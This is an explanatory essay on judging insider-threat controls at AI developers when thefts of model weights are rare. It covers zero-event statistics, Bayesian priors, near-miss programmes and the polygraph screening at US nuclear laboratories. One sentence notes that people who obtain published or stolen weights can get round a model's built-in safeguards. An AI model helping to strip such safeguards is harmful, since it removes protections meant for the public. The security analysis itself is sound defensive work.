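# Evaluating security controls against insider threats when the events are rare

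## What is being judged, and the kinds of evidence

Insider-threat controls are the measures an organisation takes against harm by employees, contractors and others who hold a badge, a password or confidential knowledge. One is personnel vetting, which means checking a person's background and conduct before or during their access. The others are limits on access, monitoring, channels for reporting a worrying colleague, and plans for responding to incidents. Intelligence agencies and nuclear plants have relied on such controls for decades. AI developers now need them too, because a staff member could steal a finished AI model as a computer file.

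It is hard to tell whether controls against insider threats work, because serious theft and sabotage by insiders are rare and the people responsible try to stay hidden. An organisation with excellent controls and one with poor controls may both go ten years without a known case. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI systems that betray trust, write that many of the field's established practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". Martin formerly headed the British government body that advises on personnel security. A better assessment has to combine evidence from questionnaires, audits, staged thefts and the histories of insiders who were caught.

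### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information. Until May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used the word more narrowly, only for people who exploit their legitimate access or intend to. It now applies the word to anyone who has, or once had, access or inside knowledge. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also uses the broad sense, while Martin and Mercer use the narrow one. The broad sense is better for measurement, because calculating how rare betrayal is requires a count of everyone who could have betrayed, and the narrow sense includes only those who did or intend to.

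Malicious insiders mean to do harm or to profit from it. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a 2020 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists their motives as including money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion, for instance by blackmail. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, describes in its study of AI model theft how an outsider can create the grounds for blackmail. The outsider persuades an employee to copy one unimportant-looking file, then explains how serious that was and threatens exposure unless the employee continues. Coerced insiders act against their will, but they know they are breaking the rules and they hide it, so monitoring has to detect them in the same way as insiders motivated by money. They are harder to identify through vetting, because a background check can reveal debts, but someone with a clean record can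 be coerced at any time by a threat against a relative.

Careless insiders hold the door for a stranger, lose a portable drive or send a document to the wrong address. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to such people, but they fall outside the question of how to evaluate controls against rare crimes, because their mistakes are common enough to count and aren't planned to avoid detection. The remedies also differ. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a short research overview, suggests better training or procedures for honest errors and more engaged staff for negligence. If a firm pools all its incidents in one statistic, the total could halve after a training course without showing whether theft had changed.

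Some insiders are hard to classify as deliberate or unwitting. A recruiter for a foreign state can hide that role, and RAND points out that the cover story can fit the target's own convictions. For example, the recruiter might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a scheme to slow it down. An employee who copies material for the scheme is wrong about who will benefit but knows that the copying is forbidden, so the act is deliberate. The IAEA uses the term "unwitting insider" for someone who unknowingly opens an infected attachment.

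### Why nobody can take back a copy of model weights

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The weights are stored as files, which total some terabytes for the largest models. According to RAND, a thief who copies the files needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture is the plan for how the numbers fit together, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves. The developer can neither monitor nor restrict the use of a model running on the thief's own machines.

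Owners of stolen physical goods often have a chance to recover them. The IAEA includes locating and recovering stolen nuclear material among its protective measures, and a stocktake can show that material is gone. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft. The thief can make more copies, and a court order covers only the ones the police know about. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, notes that nobody can recall a model after release and that users can get round its built-in safeguards. The same is true when a thief publishes stolen weights. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

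A stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it, but an alarm that rings an hour after the copy has left the building may help convict the thief without protecting the weights. Because the first failure may be the only one that matters, a developer also cannot improve its controls by trial and error, as a supermarket does with shoplifting.

### Four ways a control can work

A control can deter insiders from attempting harm, screen out people likely to attempt it, detect attempts, or limit what any one person can take. Different evidence would show success for each of these purposes.

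Martin and Mercer describe deterrence as discouraging would-be insiders by making them feel vulnerable to detection. Because it depends on what staff believe, a dummy camera deters as well as a real one while staff are fooled, and even an excellent monitoring system deters no one if nobody has heard of it. The relevant evidence is therefore how likely staff think they are to be caught, and whether behaviour changed after the employer announced a control, ideally compared with an office where it announced nothing. Counting thefts is a poor substitute because it doesn't show how many people were deterred.

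Screening out means refusing access to people who seem likely to abuse it, or withdrawing access they already have. To test it properly one would compare the later conduct of the people who passed with that of the people who failed. The employer never sees the second half of that comparison, since those who failed never got the access. There is also a limit on what a check before hiring could achieve even if it were perfect. Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders became active after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. (Known is an important word there; an infiltrator trained by an intelligence service may also be the hardest to discover.)

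Detection is easier to study than prevention. The IAEA calls preventive measures "difficult to evaluate quantitatively" but says the likelihood of detection and the timeliness of the response can often be quantified. An evaluator can stage twenty thefts, count how many set off an alarm and time the guards. The results support conclusions only about thefts that resemble the staged ones, and a real insider may know where the alarms are and choose another route.

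Limits on access include permissions, caps on how much data can leave a system, and rules that two people must act together. They do not depend on anyone's character or state of mind. RAND urges AI developers to cut the number of people with authorised access to weights. The IAEA classes limits on access as preventive measures, which it considers hard to quantify. That seems too pessimistic for computer files, because an evaluator can list the accounts that can read the weights and then try to exceed the cap. An insider can still steal slowly by taking many amounts that are each too small to trigger an alarm, so a cap on single transfers needs a cap on the running total as well. Access also tends to grow, because people change jobs and keep their old permissions, so a list of accounts can be out of date within months.

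Many measures do more than one of these jobs. Logging every file transfer detects theft, and also deters it if staff know about the logs. Checking that the logs are complete does not test whether they deter theft.

### Four kinds of evidence, from one office

In a hypothetical office, thirty engineers work with model weights. A rule forbids copying the weights to portable drives, and software on every laptop is supposed to block such drives and alert the security team.

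In a self-assessment, an organisation judges its own controls, usually against a questionnaire or standard. For example, a security manager reads the question "Do you block portable drives?" and ticks yes.

An audit is an examination of controls by people independent of those who run them. An outside examiner picks ten of the thirty laptops, looks at the settings and reads the record of past alerts.

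Incident-based evidence is what one infers from known harmful events, or from the lack of them. The manager, for example, observes that in three years nobody has found the office's weights anywhere they should not be.

A planted test uses a staged insider act or a fake job applicant to check whether the controls detect it. For example, a director might privately ask an engineer to plug in a drive and try to copy a dummy file, then wait to see whether the security team calls.

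Fake phishing emails are similar to planted tests. An organisation sends its own staff a fraudulent-looking message and counts who responds. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this as an example of experimentation. The exercise measures carelessness, but the same design can be applied to deliberate acts. The guide also treats incident data as suspect when only a few parts of an organisation report to the database. Insider threats present a more serious problem than incomplete reporting, because covert insiders lead organisations to "mistake the absence of evidence for evidence of absence", as Martin and Mercer warn. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had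 never become public.

### Existence, operation and effect

People who ask whether a control "works" may be asking whether it is implemented correctly, whether it operates as intended, or whether it produces the desired outcome, which is to reduce harm. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) defines an assessment as something that should determine all three.

In the imagined office, existence means that the blocking software is on all thirty laptops. Operation means that when someone plugs in a drive, the software blocks it, an alert goes out, and a person reads the alert and acts. Effect means that fewer weights leave the office than would have left without the software. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. The software may be on every laptop but set to record drives without blocking them. Or it may block every drive while the thief uploads the weights to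 a private account. Conversely, software that has been broken for months may still have an effect if the engineers believe it works.

Schroeder and colleagues have a separate category for implementation, with examples such as the percentage of systems with up-to-date patches. Their effectiveness category combines operation and effect, since it covers both how well controls are working and whether they achieve the desired outcome. One of their examples is a chart of the share of incidents due to badly configured access controls over five years. This is a sensible measure for common incidents, but an office with no known thefts has no share to plot. Its evaluators may be tempted to treat evidence that a control operates well as evidence of its effect, for example by concluding from a successful alarm test that the weights are safe.

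The manager's tick is a claim that a control exists. A developer's statement that it meets one of RAND's five security levels, each a set of measures matched to a class of attacker, is also primarily a claim that controls exist. The auditor can confirm that a control exists and can use the record of alerts to check part of how it operates. The planted copy directly tests how the control operates against one kind of theft. Only incidents provide direct evidence of a control's effect, and there are very few of them.

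### Measures for rare offenders

The remaining terms are numerical. Suppose a firm has 5,005 staff, 5 of whom are thieves, and runs a check that flags 4 of the thieves and 250 of the 5,000 innocent people.

| Term | Meaning | In this firm |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of a population that has the trait sought | 5 of 5,005, about 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | Share of real offenders that the check flags | 4 of 5, or 80% |
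| False-positive rate | Share of innocent people that the check flags | 250 of 5,000, or 5% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are real offenders | 4 of 254, about 1.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another | 80% ÷ 5% = 16 |

More than 98 of every 100 people the check flags are innocent, despite its respectable sensitivity and false-positive rate, because the base rate is low. Before the check, the odds that a given employee is a thief are 5 to 5,000, or 1 to 1,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of 16, which gives 16 to 1,000, the same as the 4 thieves to 250 innocent people among those flagged. Unlike the firm in this example, a real firm does not know how many thieves it has, so it cannot calculate the check's sensitivity directly.

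An observer can also use likelihood ratios to weigh evidence about the controls themselves. Suppose an office with sound monitoring would catch a planted copy 90% of the time, and an office with weak monitoring 30% of the time. A catch is three times as probable if the monitoring is sound, so an observer who began at even odds should move to 3 to 1. Now suppose 99% of sound offices would tick yes on the questionnaire, and 90% of weak ones. The ratio is 1.1, so a tick should move the same observer only from even odds to 1.1 to 1. These percentages are invented, and most of the disagreement about real controls is over what the percentages should be.

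Measuring how often rare events occur also requires a unit of exposure, such as the organisation-year, which is one organisation observed for one year. Three AI developers observed for four years each make twelve organisation-years. Twelve organisation-years with no known theft are stronger evidence that controls work if weak controls would have allowed many thefts in that time and someone would have noticed most of them.

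## What a record of no known thefts shows

An AI developer might have 500 staff who can reach its model weights and no known theft in four years. Four years is a short time to look for something so rare, so the record would be weak evidence if the head of security presented it to the board as proof that the controls work.

### The rule of three

We assume for now that every theft is discovered. If thefts happen independently at a constant average rate of r a year, the number of thefts follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none in four years is e^(−4r), where e is about 2.718. That probability is 1.8% at an average of one theft a year and 67% at one every ten years.

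The conventional 95% upper bound on the theft rate is the rate at which four clean years would have a 5% chance. Setting e^(−4r) equal to 0.05 gives 4r = 3.0, so r = 0.75 thefts a year. At that rate, a developer would have a 53% chance of at least one theft in the following year (1 − e^(−0.75)). By this standard, four clean years cannot rule out controls so weak that a theft in the next year is more likely than not.

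For any other period, the limit is three divided by the number of years. Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of n patients has a complication, we can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they have not yet seen a disaster with a procedure. Counting person-years instead of years does not lower the developer's limit. Its 500 staff over four years make 2,000 person-years, which caps the rate at 0.15% per employee per year, or the same 0.75 thefts a year across all 500.

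The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, but only because 167 patients are too few to support a smaller bound. Combining bounds also compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If the developer had four offices and calculated a bound of 0.75 thefts a year for each, the sum would be 3, although the bound for the whole company, which has had four years without a known theft, is still 0.75.

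### Thefts that nobody discovers

The developer may never learn that someone has copied its weights. Suppose it discovers half of all thefts. Known thefts then occur at half the true rate, so a bound of 0.75 known thefts a year implies a bound of 1.5 thefts a year in total. At that rate, a developer that knew of no thefts after four years would have missed three on average. If it discovers only one theft in ten, the bound is 7.5 a year.

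The share of thefts that are discovered cannot be calculated from the incident log, because the log omits undiscovered thefts. Discovery also takes time, so the most recent year should count for less than a full year of observation. A theft from last month may surface in a police investigation two years from now.

Better monitoring can make a record look worse. Suppose a careful developer suffers 0.1 thefts a year and discovers 80% of them, while a careless one suffers 0.2 and discovers 20%. The careful developer then discovers 0.08 thefts a year on average, and the careless one 0.04. The chance of four years with no known theft is 73% for the careful developer and 85% for the careless one, so a clean record on its own is slight evidence that it belongs to the careless developer.

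### Telling good controls from better ones

A board deciding whether to pay for stronger controls needs a comparison more than an upper bound. Suppose ordinary controls allow 0.1 thefts a year and stronger ones allow 0.05, and assume again that every theft is discovered. The probability of four years without a theft is 67% under ordinary controls and 82% under stronger ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.22, which would move someone from even odds to 55% confidence that the developer has the stronger controls.

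Each further clean year multiplies the ratio by about 1.05. It takes 60 organisation-years (3.0/0.05) for the ratio to reach 20, which would move even odds to about 95% confidence. If only half of thefts are discovered, it takes 120. One known theft in the four years would also be weak evidence, favouring the ordinary controls by only 1.6 to 1.

The same four-year record is much better evidence about whether the controls are terrible. Four years without a theft are 37 times as likely if the rate is 0.1 thefts a year as they are if the rate is one a year. So the head of security can fairly tell the board that the controls are probably not disastrous, provided there is some reason to think that thefts would have been discovered.

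### How far the starting belief decides the answer

Bayesian statistics combines a record with what the observer believed beforehand, the prior. For a Poisson rate the convenient prior is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. One can think of them as an imaginary earlier record of a thefts in b years, with an expected rate of a/b. After t more years without a theft, a stays the same and b becomes b + t. The probability of at least one theft in the following year is then

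1 − ((b + t) / (b + t + 1))^a.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive this formula for a computer program that has run without failing. Here it is for the developer's four years, again supposing that every theft comes to light:

| Starting belief | Expected thefts a year before | Expected thefts a year after | Chance of a theft next year |
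|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist: one theft in 20 years (a = 1, b = 20) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Unsure pessimist: one theft in 2 years (a = 1, b = 2) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 14% |
| Every rate equally plausible (a = 1, b = 0) | undefined | 0.25 | 20% |
| Firm pessimist: five thefts in 10 years (a = 5, b = 10) | 0.5 | 0.36 | 29% |

All four observers have seen the same record, and their forecasts range from 4% to 29%. The two pessimists began with the same expected rate, but the firm one reasons as if five thefts had already happened, so four years without a known theft do little to lower that forecast. The optimist's forecast hardly changes because the optimist already expected a clean record.

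Choosing a neutral prior does not settle the disagreement, because different neutral priors give different answers. The one in the table, which treats every rate as equally plausible, reproduces the rule of three exactly, with a 95% limit of 0.75. But it treats a thousand thefts a year as no less plausible than one. Another standard choice sets a at one half, which cuts the expected rate from 0.25 to 0.125. Littlewood and Strigini show that letting both parameters shrink towards zero, the usual way to minimise the prior's influence, does not work when there have been no failures. Winkler and colleagues found the same problem with proportions. After ten patients without a reaction, the 95% limit on the risk can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on which supposedly uninformative prior the statistician picks.

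They recommend basing the prior on actual knowledge. In the contrast-agent example, a prior centred on the old agent's risk lowers the 95% limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. The developer has no old agent to start from, so it needs other evidence, such as audits and planted tests, to justify an optimistic prior. A board given the 4% figure should ask what evidence supports the 20 imaginary years behind it.

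Choosing a high figure out of caution can also lead to bad decisions. Smith, Winkler and Fryback took up the subject after Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, following about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. With no false positives on record, the simplest estimate of the false-positive rate is zero, which, as *The First Positive* (2000) notes, would make the diagnosis certain. Using the rule of three's cautious upper bound for that rate, the probability that the baby had the disorder was only 1.8%. Using a prior based on expert advice, it was 5.3%. The cautious figure was therefore the most likely to make a doctor dismiss a sick child's result, and a security team could make the same mistake with an alarm that rings for the first time after years of silence.

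### What engineers of aircraft software found

Engineers faced a harder version of this problem when computers took over the controls of aircraft. Civil airliners were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini found that if someone starts out considering every failure rate equally plausible, a failure-free test gives them only an even chance that the system will run as long again without failing. By the same reasoning, four years without a known theft would give the developer an even chance of four more. On that basis, concluding that a system will typically run for a billion hours without failing would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is over 100,000 years.

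A strong prior belief shortens the test needed, but the conclusion then rests mainly on that belief. In one of their examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure. To conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a million more, the tester would need to have put that chance at about 46% before the test began.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion by calculating how long a laboratory would have to wait for a single failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces it to 114 years.

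They also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, two will hardly ever fail together provided their failures are independent, but that independence must itself be proved. Suppose two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours, hundreds of times more often than the independent model predicts. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would go on believing the model. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million test inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would allow. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that is hard for one team's program tends to be hard for the others.

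When security staff multiply the miss rates of layered controls, they assume the controls fail independently. If vetting, monitoring and a two-person rule each miss one thief in ten, the calculated miss rate is one in a thousand. But one thief in twenty might be a senior administrator who passed vetting years ago, can edit the logs, and has colleagues who approve requests without reading them. That person would get past all three controls, so the overall miss rate would be at least 5%, fifty times the calculated figure.

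Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, stood by their basic message but denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, but doubt had shifted to other questions, such as whether the mechanism that decides if a test run passed can be trusted. The developer faced that doubt from the start, because whether a year counts as clean depends on its own ability to notice a theft.

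### Pooling developers

The obvious way to get 60 organisation-years is to combine companies. Fifteen developers observed for four years would supply them, and if none had a known theft the rule of three would put the average rate at no more than 0.05 per developer per year. (Real AI companies could not start from a blank sheet, since some of their staff have faced charges of taking secrets.)

A board wants to know its own company's theft rate, but the pooled record gives only an average. Fifteen developers at 0.05 thefts a year each make 0.75 in total, and the record is compatible with one developer accounting for all of it. The average applies to a particular company only if the companies are relevantly alike. Littlewood and Strigini make this objection to arguments from past products. Besides the error from a small sample, they note, the new product may not belong to the sampled population,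 and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Nobody has one for security departments either. Even a perfect record among similar cases supports only a modest claim. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts, their formula, which assumes no prior knowledge of the method, puts the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten out of ten.

Pooling also assumes that thefts at different developers are independent. Suppose thefts happen only when a foreign state decides to go after model weights, and that it has a 10% chance of starting each year. There is a 66% chance that it does nothing for four years, in which case all fifteen developers would have clean records even if none of them had any controls. Perfect controls everywhere would guarantee clean records, so the likelihood ratio favoring perfect controls over none is at most about 1.5. Adding another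 hundred developers would not raise that limit, because their records would all depend on the same state's decision each year.

Pooling helps most against threats that arise separately in each company, such as an employee with gambling debts, and least against a coordinated campaign, the threat that worries governments most.

### Counting near misses

When disasters are too rare to count, one can count the events that might have led to them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for reactors since 1979. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how its staff screen the event reports that plant operators must file. For events that look serious, they use a computer model of the plant to calculate the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. If equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they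 calculate how much that raised the probability of core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, as "important" if it is at least one in ten thousand, and as "significant" if it is at least one in a thousand.

According to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), operators filed 165 reports in 2024. NRC staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, of which nine were precursors. They added a tenth from an inspection that had found an unreported problem. In one case, a unit of the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply, and the modelled chance of core damage was four in a million. The NRC thus obtained ten graded observations from a year in which counting damaged cores would have provided little information.

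The programme has limits even in the field it was designed for. It recorded 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, but two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of the danger. Hunter takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective, which is a generous conclusion to draw from about seven events a year. Failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in the latest three years, equalling the programme's record, yet there was still no statistically significant trend.

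An AI developer could log near misses too, for example every blocked attempt to copy weights, but it would lack a model of what would have happened next. Say it logs twelve such attempts in four years. If each had a 1% chance of ending in theft, that makes 0.03 thefts a year; if each had a 10% chance, it makes 0.3. The estimate depends on a percentage that nobody has measured. The NRC can estimate its percentages because pumps and valves have failure histories and the plant's layout determines which of them must fail next for an accident to happen. It is harder to predict whether an engineer whose first attempt fails will give up or try another way.

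The count of blocked attempts is also ambiguous, because it rises both when more people try to steal and when monitoring improves. The NRC leaves security out of its precursor programme unless it bears on core damage. Hunter excludes a 2024 security finding at the Millstone plant for that reason, and the commission covers security in a separate *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

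A log of near misses is still worth keeping because investigators can study each blocked attempt to find out which control stopped it and which had already failed.

### Why a thinking adversary is worse than a failing machine

All the calculations so far assume that the future will resemble the past. Butler and Finelli assume a constant chance of failure per input and note that the testing problem gets harder without this assumption. The assumption is tolerable for a flight computer because nobody is looking for the input that will crash the program, so a fault that one input in a billion triggers can go unnoticed for years of flying. But an insider who knows of a comparable gap in a developer's controls will use it at the first attempt.

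The rate of attempted theft also rises with the value of what there is to steal. Suppose the expected number of thefts doubles every year as the weights become more valuable. Four years without a theft still limits the expected total for those years to three, but most of that total now falls in the last year, and the bound for the coming year is 3.2 thefts, compared with 0.75 under a constant rate. The rule of three still holds for the past four years, but using it to forecast next year requires assuming that thieves will be no more numerous or capable than before.

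Adversaries also respond to the controls. Littlewood and Strigini warn that reinforcing one part of a mechanical structure can shift strain to another part that was not designed for it. Unlike mechanical strain, a thief who finds portable drives blocked will deliberately look for a weakness elsewhere. Three years without a known theft under the old controls and one under the new are therefore not four years of evidence about the same thing, since the thieves may have changed their methods too.

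Skilled thieves also distort the record because, unlike broken pumps, they try to hide what they do. A foreign intelligence service that wants the weights badly enough will train its recruit to avoid the alarms, so the most serious thefts are probably the least likely to be discovered. The developer therefore cannot use the share of clumsy thefts it catches to estimate the total number of thefts.

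People are easier to protect against than machines in one respect, because they can be deterred. Deterrence may partly explain four years without a known theft, but it can end when an engineer discovers that nobody reads the alerts, and the record would not show that change.

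## Polygraph screening at US nuclear laboratories

In 1999 the US Department of Energy, which manages the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began giving polygraph tests to employees who were not under suspicion, in order to find or deter spies. The scientists who later reviewed the programme had no count of spies caught and missed, so they had to estimate the test's accuracy from other evidence, then calculate how a test that accurate would perform on thousands of people, most of them loyal.

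### The Wen Ho Lee affair

The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* traces the programme to intelligence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory. Prosecutors brought 59 felony counts over his handling of classified information but never charged him with espionage. Lee pleaded guilty to one count.

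An appendix to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes Lee's three polygraph tests. Lee passed the first, for the FBI, in 1984. In December 1998 an examiner working for the Department of Energy asked four questions, including whether Lee had ever committed espionage against the United States, and found no deception. The department's supervisors then reviewed the charts and could not substantiate that opinion. The FBI's polygraph unit reviewed the same charts and judged the results inconclusive, if not deceptive. In the third test, in February 1999, an FBI examiner judged two answers deceptive and two inconclusive. Lee was never tried for espionage, so there is no verdict against which to check these readings.

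The department began by testing about 800 people in high-risk programmes. In late 1999 Congress made screening compulsory and extended it to about 13,000 employees, then widened the programme again the next year. Many laboratory scientists objected that the test had no sound scientific basis. In November 2000 the department commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to review the research, particularly on screening, and the National Research Council appointed a committee to do it.

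### What the examiner measures

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance. None of these reveals a lie directly, so the examiner compares a person's reactions to different questions. Relevant questions, such as "Have you been involved in espionage against the United States?", concern the matter under investigation. Comparison questions, such as whether the person ever stole a small object from work, are meant to unsettle honest people too. If the relevant questions produce the stronger reaction, the examiner suspects deception.

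After a crime, a polygraph examiner can ask about a particular act, such as taking a certain file home yesterday. Screening isn't prompted by a known act, so the examiner can ask only general questions about spying, sabotage or disclosing secrets. Honest employees may not be sure of the true answer. The committee gives the example of someone who went to the bathroom and left a classified computer without its secure screen saver on, and who may wonder whether that counts.

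### Fifty-seven studies, almost none of screening

The committee found 57 studies good enough to use, 50 from laboratories and seven from the field. In most of the laboratory studies, volunteers such as students or military trainees took a polygraph test after some of them had committed a mock crime. The field studies used old case files in which a confession or other strong evidence indicated who was guilty.

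The National Research Council compared the studies using an accuracy index that is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect test. It can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar reacts more strongly than a randomly chosen truthful person. The middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. But in studies where examiners wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars they caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

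All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, although four imitated screening by following the mock crime with general questions. Real screening is hard to study because scoring the test requires knowing who is lying. A researcher can decide who will lie in a laboratory, but can't tell an undiscovered spy from a loyal employee in a screening programme. According to the National Research Council, government agencies had not settled whether the test was meant to find major violations or to draw out admissions of any size, and they did not collect the data needed to estimate its accuracy.

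The only available study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. It gave an index of 0.81 but fell below the committee's minimum standards. Its questions were about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, which are far easier to verify than spying.

The Defense Department's polygraph institute had tested the Department of Energy's polygraph format, the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, in trials where people played spies. In the one version that met the committee's standards, examiners caught about 85% of the deceptive subjects and cleared about 78% of the truthful ones, for an accuracy index of 0.90. But the design inflated these results. Deceptive subjects were told to confess as soon as the examiner confronted them, so if a flagged subject denied deception, the examiner knew that the flag was probably wrong. The examiner could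 then look for an innocent explanation, and finding one could remove the subject from the study. This eliminated some false alarms from the results, while nobody looked for reasons to discard the correct flags.

The committee concluded that tests about specific incidents can separate lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It judged that screening was almost certainly less accurate.

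### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what this meant for the laboratories, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and gave the polygraph an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered too generous. The result depends on the threshold, which is how strong a reaction must be for someone to fail. People with fairly weak reactions fail under a "suspicious" threshold, but only those with strong reactions fail under a "friendly" one.

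| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 5 | 51 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

The suspicious threshold flags 1,606 people for investigation, including 8 of the 10 spies. The friendly threshold flags only 41, but 8 of the 10 spies keep their access. The friendly threshold classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but that figure means little because a test that passed everyone would be right 99.9% of the time.

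Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a more accurate test reduces both. The committee's model assumes that the reactions of liars and of truthful people follow two bell curves of equal width. In that model, if the accuracy index falls to 0.80 and the test must still catch eight spies, about 3,600 innocent people fail. To catch eight spies and flag only eight innocent people, the test would need an index of about 0.998.

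The base rate matters even more. The National Research Council calculates that if the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83% of those who failed would be guilty with the suspicious threshold and 98% with the friendly one. A polygraph can therefore be useful to a detective even though almost all the laboratory employees who fail it, tested with the same machine and the same skill, are loyal.

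Passing the test is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. With the friendly threshold, which few people fail, a pass lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245. Yet the committee gathered from officials at several agencies that many officials regarded a pass as clearing a person of suspicion. Those agencies seemed to be using friendly thresholds. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department tests, only 290 people, about 3%, reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive. In the committee's model, a test that 3% of people fail catches about half the spies if its accuracy index is 0.90, and just over a quarter if it is 0.81.

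The same arithmetic applies to any screen with similar error rates, including software that scores employees for suspicious behaviour. If one of an AI developer's 500 staff with access to model weights were a thief, a screen with the same error rates as the suspicious polygraph would flag about 80 innocent staff and have a one-in-five chance of missing the thief.

### How polygraph practitioners answered

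The American Polygraph Association, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarises, cites 80 research projects since 1980 that put accuracy between 80% and 98%. It concedes that most of them concerned specific incidents and blames a lack of funding for the shortage of screening studies. It sees no reason to expect a substantial drop in accuracy in screening, because examiners record the same bodily responses as in specific-incident tests. This argument overlooks the fact that screening questions are vaguer. The instrument may record a racing heart equally well in both kinds of test, but the reason for it is much less clear when the question is vague.

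Practitioners also argue that laboratory studies understate accuracy because volunteers have much less to lose than real spies. The committee found neither a compelling theory nor clear evidence for this. High stakes may frighten innocent people too. The committee added that medical tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first trials, where conditions are better controlled.

Screening would work poorly even at the association's best accuracy figure. A test that was right about 98% of spies and 98% of innocent people would flag nearly all of the ten spies, but also about 200 loyal employees, so fewer than 5% of those flagged would be spies.

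### Deterrence and confessions

A stronger defence of the polygraph is that screening can produce useful results even if the test cannot detect lies. In *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy*, testimony to a Senate committee, then deputy energy secretary McSlarrow (2003) accepted many of the doubts about accuracy. But McSlarrow said, without giving numbers, that screening at other agencies had detected job applicants acting for foreign governments and had led employees to admit giving classified information to foreign intelligence services.

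Confessions avoid the base-rate problem because investigators can check what a person admits. A National Research Council committee heard many accounts of such confessions and did not doubt them, noting that other evidence had later confirmed many of the admissions. But some people confess before the examiner has recorded any reactions, so their confessions cannot show that the polygraph detects lies. A fair test would compare the polygraph with an identical interview using a nonworking machine that the subject believes is real. The committee knew of no evidence that the working machine produces more confessions than a nonworking one would.

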